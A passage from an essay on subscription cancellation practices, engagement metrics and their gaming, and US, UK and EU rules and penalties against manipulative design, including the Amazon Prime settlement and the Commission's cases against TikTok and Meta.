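A team can also game a guardrail by choosing one that its changes are unlikely to affect, such as app crashes, or by splitting a harmful change across several launches. Ten launches that each add half a point of unwanted payments all stay within the one-point limit, but together they add five points.

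### Holdouts

A holdout detects that kind of accumulation because it compares the current product with one that lacks all ten changes. It can also expose gaming of a short-term proxy. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that people active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60, and starts sending notifications every 7 days. Activity at 7 days rises, but it may no longer predict activity at 60 days as it did before.

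To keep a holdout, a company has to maintain two versions of its product and withhold improvements from some customers. A holdout may be of little use to a small company, since 0.5% of 20,000 customers is only 100 people.

Teams usually stop experiments with very large effects early, so long-running experiments underrepresent the worst changes. A holdout's usefulness also depends on the outcome it tracks. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies use holdouts to set team goals over six to twelve months. If the goal is daily users, a team can meet it by making the product harder to stop using.

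### Measures of regret and later use

To find unwilling customers, a company can check whether people who tried to cancel still use what they pay for. It can also ask a sample of them, a month or more later, whether they meant to stay. The sample has to include people who no longer open the app. The question will remind some of them to cancel, and a retention team will notice the lost payments, but the company was collecting that money by mistake.

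A team can word the question to get the answer it wants. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop found that "worth your time" was a low standard that most posts met. A team can also inflate use, for instance by counting opened emails or benefits that activate automatically. A company should settle the question and the definition of use before it sees any results.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose using such estimates to decide when a system should not act. Their recommender suggests an outing only if the probability that the person will gain from it, after travel costs, is above a set threshold. A second version suggests one only if the expected regret, compared with the person's best alternative, is small. A subscription company could apply the same test before trying to talk someone out of cancelling.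 But Uğurel and Yabe tested the idea only on simulated travellers, whose true preferences they knew. A real company would have to estimate the customer's gain, and would profit from overestimating it.

### Independent review and pay

Someone other than the metric's owner should judge whether these limits hold. Amazon's Shopping Design team could document accidental Prime sign-ups but couldn't change the pages, and OpenAI's managers overruled the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o. A reviewer therefore needs to see the results before launch and have the authority to delay it. Any decision to overrule the reviewer should also be made by someone who doesn't own the metric.

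A company that runs 10,000 tests a year can't realistically review them all, but it could review the ones that make leaving harder. If those are 1% of the tests and each takes two days to review, the work comes to 200 days, or roughly one full-time job. Delay is a larger drawback than the reviewers' time. Teams can avoid review by describing a new obstacle as a minor change in wording, so reviewers should also check a random sample of changes that nobody referred to them. Reviewers won't stay independent if the head of the retention team decides their promotions.

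The way staff are paid can undo these changes to metrics. A company could replace a bonus like AOL's, paid for talking customers out of cancelling, with one paid only if the customer is still using the service 60 days later. Staff would wait longer for their money and would sometimes lose it because a customer moved house. To earn the bonus, some would phone customers on day 59 and ask them to log in.

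Adding a second number to managers' bonus formula may change little. If subscriber growth counts for 80% and customer trust for 20%, a manager who raises the first by 10% and lowers the second by 10% still earns a larger bonus. Under a stricter rule, managers would get no growth bonus once unwanted charges passed a fixed limit. They would then have a strong interest in how the company counts unwanted charges, so the count should come from people whose pay doesn't depend on it.

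## Laws, penalties and court orders

Google showed fewer ads because it found in experiments that the extra ones lost money in the long run. Amazon's managers knew that some customers were joining Prime by accident, but according to the FTC they made lasting changes only under regulatory pressure. When a harmful practice remains profitable, pressure to end it usually has to come from outside the company. Governments have tried detailed rules about cancelling, broader bans on manipulative design, and cases against individual companies.

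### Rules about cancelling

In October 2024, the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required sellers to make leaving a subscription at least as easy as joining it. ROSCA requires only a "simple" way to cancel, and Amazon and the FTC could dispute for years what that meant. Under the new rule, anyone could have checked compliance by comparing the steps for joining with the steps for leaving. According to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026), the rule would have covered negative options in all media.

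A federal appeals court annulled the FTC's negative option rule in July 2025, days before companies had to comply with its main provisions. The court objected to the FTC's procedure and didn't decide whether the rule was good policy. The agency must publish a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives for any rule with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, but it skipped this step because it had estimated a smaller effect. The FTC estimated that about 106,000 companies sold negative options, so an average cost of about $940 per company would reach the threshold.

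The ruling restored a 1973 rule that covers only "prenotification" plans, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. In such a plan, a seller ships a product every month and bills customers who don't reject it in time. The rule doesn't cover streaming services or Prime.

The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking on March 11, 2026. In its notice, the agency included no draft text and asked whether a new rule is necessary, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). The comment period ended on April 13. The previous attempt took five years from first notice to final rule, so another federal rule could be years away.

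Cities and states have moved faster. New York City announced a click-to-cancel rule in July 2026, and it took effect on October 1, according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026). Subscriptions there must be as easy to cancel as they are to sign up for. *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US* (Williams, 2026) describes widespread support for such laws. Since July 2025, California has let companies make an offer during online cancellation, such as a half-price membership, if a "click to cancel" button stays visible beside it.

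Since July 2022, Germany has required companies that sell ongoing contracts to consumers online to put a clearly labelled cancellation button on their websites. The button must lead to a page where the customer identifies the contract and confirms the cancellation. If a company doesn't provide this, customers can end the contract at any time without notice. This sanction applies even if no regulator notices the problem, but it helps only customers who know about it.

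Besides rules on cancellation, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for reminders before a subscription renews and a cooling-off period after a free trial turns into a paid contract. Reminders could help people who have forgotten a subscription and so would never look for a cancel button. The government said in 2025 that these rules would start no earlier than autumn 2026, later than it had planned. Since April 2025, the UK's competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for other breaches of consumer law.

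Payment companies also impose requirements. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) covers card rules alongside ROSCA and cancellation law. A card network can act without a lawsuit, and a merchant that can no longer take cards can't collect subscription fees. But networks also earn money from recurring payments, so their interests only partly match the customer's.

### Bans on manipulation

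The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The ban is broad because a rule about specific features, such as buttons, becomes outdated when companies invent a different trick. It doesn't apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law, or to ordinary subscription businesses. The European Commission issued the first fine under the Act in December 2025. It fined X €120 million, partly for the design of its blue checkmark, which the Commission considered deceptive because anyone could buy one.

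The EU's AI Act has a narrower ban, in force since February 2025. Companies may not use AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation, in ways likely to cause significant harm. A $15 charge probably isn't significant harm. A model that gets a heavily indebted gambler to return to a betting app might cause such harm, but a regulator would have to show that the system distorted the gambler's behaviour in a way the Act prohibits. Because the ban covers only AI systems, it doesn't apply to a manager who picks a misleading button from test results.

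On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every company that sells to consumers online. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would also list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could update the list without a new law. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements. Parliament and the member states must still approve the Act, and its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

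Two of the proposed definitions matter for retention. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that EU consumer law protects from distortion. This would make it easier to challenge a feed that is free but hard to leave. The proposal would also recognize that personal circumstances, which could include a gambling addiction, can make someone vulnerable.

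Gamblers would still not be fully protected. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the article on personalized advertising doesn't contain one, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. The article would stop companies from targeting advertisements at known minors, or by using sensitive data such as health records. Sky Betting targeted RTM, the gambler who sued it, based on his value as a customer. An operator that did the same using records of bets and deposits might not break the new article.

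### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission is also using the Digital Services Act to challenge features that keep people scrolling. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to users' well-being. The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok on February 6, 2026, and against Meta on July 10. These findings are formal accusations that the companies can contest, and neither case has produced a final decision or a fine.

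In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender system. It says TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It also considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok's own test, quoted in Kentucky's lawsuit, supports this criticism, since a 60-minute prompt lowered teenagers' average use by only a minute and a half.

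The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says Meta should switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The first two changes are easy to check by opening the app. To check the third, the Commission would need to decide how much the recommender may rely on engagement and how to measure that.

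In a further finding on November 6, the Commission accused TikTok of letting its For You feed draw users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The officials deliberately examined videos that were legal and allowed by TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm came from repetition.

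Commission investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos. They concluded that TikTok's "dispersion" system, which is supposed to vary the feed, was ineffective, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. One official said the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm, so other regulators can also test what a feed does without reading its code. However, the Commission keeps its methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the results.

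Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". But TikTok's published risk report gives limited support for its safeguards. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium partly by counting the videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so removals can't show whether someone still gets five sad videos in a row. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by their effect.

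TikTok has been able to measure such effects. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, was in that group. His death doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him, but it shows the risk of testing a safety feature by withholding it from some users. A company can reduce that risk by keeping the control group small, excluding minors and ending the test as soon as the result is clear.

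The legal basis of these cases is uncertain. *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls the basis of the Meta finding contestable and argues that the finding's strategic and symbolic dimensions explain it better. The Act doesn't name infinite scroll or limit hours of use, so the Commission has to argue that a platform failed to assess and reduce a broad risk. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act, a September 2026 proposal about children online, may give later cases a firmer basis.

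### When a penalty is large enough

A company that cares only about money will keep a harmful practice while the gain exceeds the expected penalty. If G is the gain, F the penalty, p the chance of being caught, r the annual return the company could earn on the money and t the delay in years, the practice pays when

G > p × F / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a practice earns a company $10 million and the penalty for it is $50 million. If the company has a 25% chance of being caught, would pay the penalty five years later, and can earn 8% a year on its money in the meantime, the expected penalty is worth about $8.5 million at the time of the decision, which is less than the practice earns.

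Amazon's gain from unwanted Prime memberships isn't public, so nobody outside the company can compare that gain with its $2.5 billion settlement. Amazon's annual reports include revenue from subscription services, which covers Prime fees and separate subscriptions such as audiobooks. That revenue grew from $19.2 billion in 2019 to $44.4 billion in 2024 and totalled $196 billion over the six years. The settlement equals about 1.3% of that total.

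A break-even figure is more informative. The customers eligible for automatic refunds joined between June 2019 and June 2025, so the settlement came about three years after the midpoint of that period. Discounted to the midpoint at 8% a year, the $2.5 billion was worth about $1.98 billion. The table divides this amount among the 35 million people the FTC thought had been affected and treats their fees as pure profit.

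| Chance of being caught | Expected penalty, discounted | Break-even per affected person | Months of Prime at $14.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.98 billion | $57 | 3.8 |
| 50% | $0.99 billion | $28 | 1.9 |
| 20% | $0.40 billion | $11 | 0.8 |

If Amazon had expected a 50% chance of being caught, the practice would have been profitable as long as affected customers spent an average of more than $28 on membership they didn't want. They may have spent more, because Einav and colleagues' estimate of how often people reconsider their subscriptions implies that someone who joined by mistake would pay for between five and six months. But the 35 million also include people whose cancellation was only delayed, and Amazon already refunded some members who hadn't used their benefits.

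The FTC had reason to call its settlement with Amazon historic. It said the $1 billion civil penalty was the largest it had ever won for a violation of one of its rules, and the refunds were its second-largest. Lina Khan, who led the agency when it sued, called the $2.5 billion total a drop in the bucket for Amazon, which took in that amount about every day and a half in 2024, when its sales were $638 billion. But a penalty deters a practice if it exceeds what the practice earned, so total sales are a poor measure of whether the penalty was large enough.

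The FTC described the $1.5 billion refund fund as full relief for customers. If that is right, and Amazon gained about as much as customers lost, the settlement left the company $1 billion worse off before discounting, which may have been enough to punish it. Even then, under the table's assumptions, the settlement would deter a company only if it expected at least a 76% chance of being caught.

The calculation leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the extra shopping that Prime members do. It also leaves out the personal liability that the court said the two executives would face if the FTC proved its case. Managers whose careers are at risk may be more cautious than the calculation implies, but they may also receive a bonus this year and be working elsewhere by the time a lawsuit is filed.

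The Digital Services Act caps fines at 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, puts the maximum for Meta at $12 billion. A hypothetical platform earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU and would lose a tenth of that EU revenue without its addictive features. Those features bring in 2.5% of its worldwide revenue a year, so the maximum fine equals 2.4 years of gains. The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and took more than two years to reach preliminary findings.

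The Act also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover against a company that doesn't comply with a decision. In the same example, that maximum is twice what the features earn each day, so the company would lose money by refusing to comply. Daily penalties suit a practice that earns money every day better than a single fine does, provided that the Commission reaches a final decision and courts uphold it.

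### Evidence that behaviour changed

Amazon changed its cancellation pages at different times in different places, which allows a rough comparison. EU customers got the clearer cancellation label before US customers did, and in July 2022 they got a two-click process, eight months before Amazon shortened the US one. The company knew how to build the clearer version and at first offered it only where regulators had objected. Legal pressure therefore explains the changes better than a new discovery about what customers wanted.

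An EU case over rewards for engagement ended faster. In April 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened proceedings the same month, TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU. TikTok gave up little because the programme was new and small. It is contesting the case over infinite scroll, which is part of its main product.

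The clearest before-and-after figures are for Britain's rules on gambling VIP schemes, but they cover the number of members, not how much those members lost. AOL's case is discouraging because New York's attorney general suspected within a year that the company was breaking its 2005 agreement.

Companies can also put obstacles in places the rule doesn't mention. Soon after Germany's cancellation button became compulsory, a court in Cologne ruled that a telecoms company couldn't ask for a customer password before letting people use it. A company could obey a strict rule about clicks and still charge an early termination fee, as Adobe did, or collect the next payment a day or two early, as the FTC accuses Uber of doing. Sibony and colleagues report that the Digital Fairness Act would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with its new digital rules. With such a clause, legislators wouldn't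 have to predict each new trick, but regulators would still have to detect it.

Researchers could measure the effect of New York City's rule by comparing cancellations, complaints and prices in the city with those in nearby New Jersey before and after October 1, 2026. The comparison would understate the benefit if a company gave customers in both places the easier process, so researchers would also need to check which process each group saw. They would need to count how many people pay for a service they aren't using, not only how many companies have compliant buttons. A company could produce that count from its own records.

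In its 2026 notice, the FTC requests some of the missing economic data: the share of consumers who accept offers to stay, how much those offers save them, and how the offers affect their ability to cancel, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026). Companies will know these figures best, but those with embarrassing results have little reason to volunteer them.

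### Objections to stricter rules

Compliance costs are harder on small companies, which have fewer customers to spread them over. The $940 per company implied by the FTC's threshold isn't a measured cost, and some companies would have spent far more. Still, a short cancellation flow is generally simpler to build than a long one. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites the European Commission's estimate that the much broader Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses to consumers, or about €30 per EU resident, including the value of lost time. The estimate comes from the institution proposing the law, and it depends on companies complying.

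Some businesses object that quick cancellation would prevent customers from hearing about useful offers. That would be a loss for some people, as the 15% who accepted Uber's $1 membership suggest. California's approach mostly avoids this loss because a company can still make the offer as long as the option to cancel stays visible.

Christopher Mufarrige, who heads consumer protection at the FTC, said automatic renewal lowers transaction costs and ensures "uninterrupted service", according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026). Few people would want to approve their phone contract every month. These benefits are a good reason not to ban automatic renewal, but a cancellation button leaves it in place for everyone who wants it.

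Critics also say that regulators use loose rules to extend their power. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) objects that the annulled US rule would have brought civil penalties for misrepresentations that had nothing to do with the negative option. A future rule could drop that part and keep the cancellation requirement. Vagueness is harder to avoid. Companies can follow a rule requiring a labelled button without legal advice, but they can also work around it. A ban on "manipulation" covers new tricks, but nobody can be sure what it prohibits until courts have decided several cases. A general ban with a list of forbidden designs, which the EU proposes, is a reasonable compromise.

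The most serious economic objection is that prices could rise. Suppose 100 people pay $10 a month for a service and 47 of them would have cancelled if they had thought about it, which matches the average in Einav and colleagues' study. If those 47 leave, the company would have to charge the other 53 almost $19 to collect the same revenue. Any increase would probably be smaller, since some would leave at that price and part of the lost revenue may have been profit, but active subscribers could well pay somewhat more.

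They would lose a subsidy from people who get nothing for their money, some of whom may be the least able to afford it. And a publisher like the one in Miller and colleagues' experiment, which earned very little from automatic renewal, would have little reason to raise its prices.

### Rules on the interface and rules on the objective

Most of these laws regulate what a customer sees and has to do. A few regulate what the company or its software tries to maximize, which suits them to different harms. New York's agreement with AOL, an early example, prohibited bonuses for persuading a minimum number of customers not to cancel.

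| Harm | Rule on the interface | Rule on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Long cancellation flow | Can limit steps and require a visible exit | Can remove bonuses for saves, but existing obstacles may stay |
| Forgotten subscription | Can require reminders; a button alone does little | Can stop managers from counting unused memberships as a success |
| Distressing feed | Can interrupt scrolling, but the same posts return | Can change which posts the system selects |
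| Offers to a compulsive gambler | Can add an unsubscribe link | Can stop a model from selecting people by predicted losses |
| Chatbot that resists a goodbye | Can ban known phrases | Can stop training that rewards longer conversations |

The off switches planned for the EU only work if people use them. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights group, argues that the Digital Fairness Act leaves users to do too much of this themselves. The experiments on inertia support this criticism. If 5% of users turn off autoplay and spend 20% less time on the app as a result, total use falls by about 1%. Switching autoplay off by default, as the Commission wants Meta to do, would affect everyone who doesn't turn it back on.

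Rules on what recommendation systems may optimize for are newer and harder to write. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. Its proposed KIDS Act would bar platforms from choosing what to show children based solely on their engagement. Martin says the idea for this rule came from the TikTok investigation.

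The word "solely" would let a platform comply by giving engagement 99% of the weight and stated preferences 1%, which would barely change its feed. Requiring more weight on stated preferences would help only if the platform had enough answers from users about what they prefer. Kuaishou gets so few that it has to predict the rest, partly from the behaviour that the new rule is meant to discount.

A regulator can avoid some of this difficulty by testing results. It could limit how often a new account that lingers on sad videos is shown another one, then check the feed with test accounts. TikTok could choose how to meet the limit, whether by changing its weights, its training or its dispersion system. But any such limit is another proxy metric. A platform could learn to recognize the test accounts, or meet the limit by showing equally upsetting videos labelled as something else, so the regulator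 would have to keep changing the test and ask real users what they had been shown.
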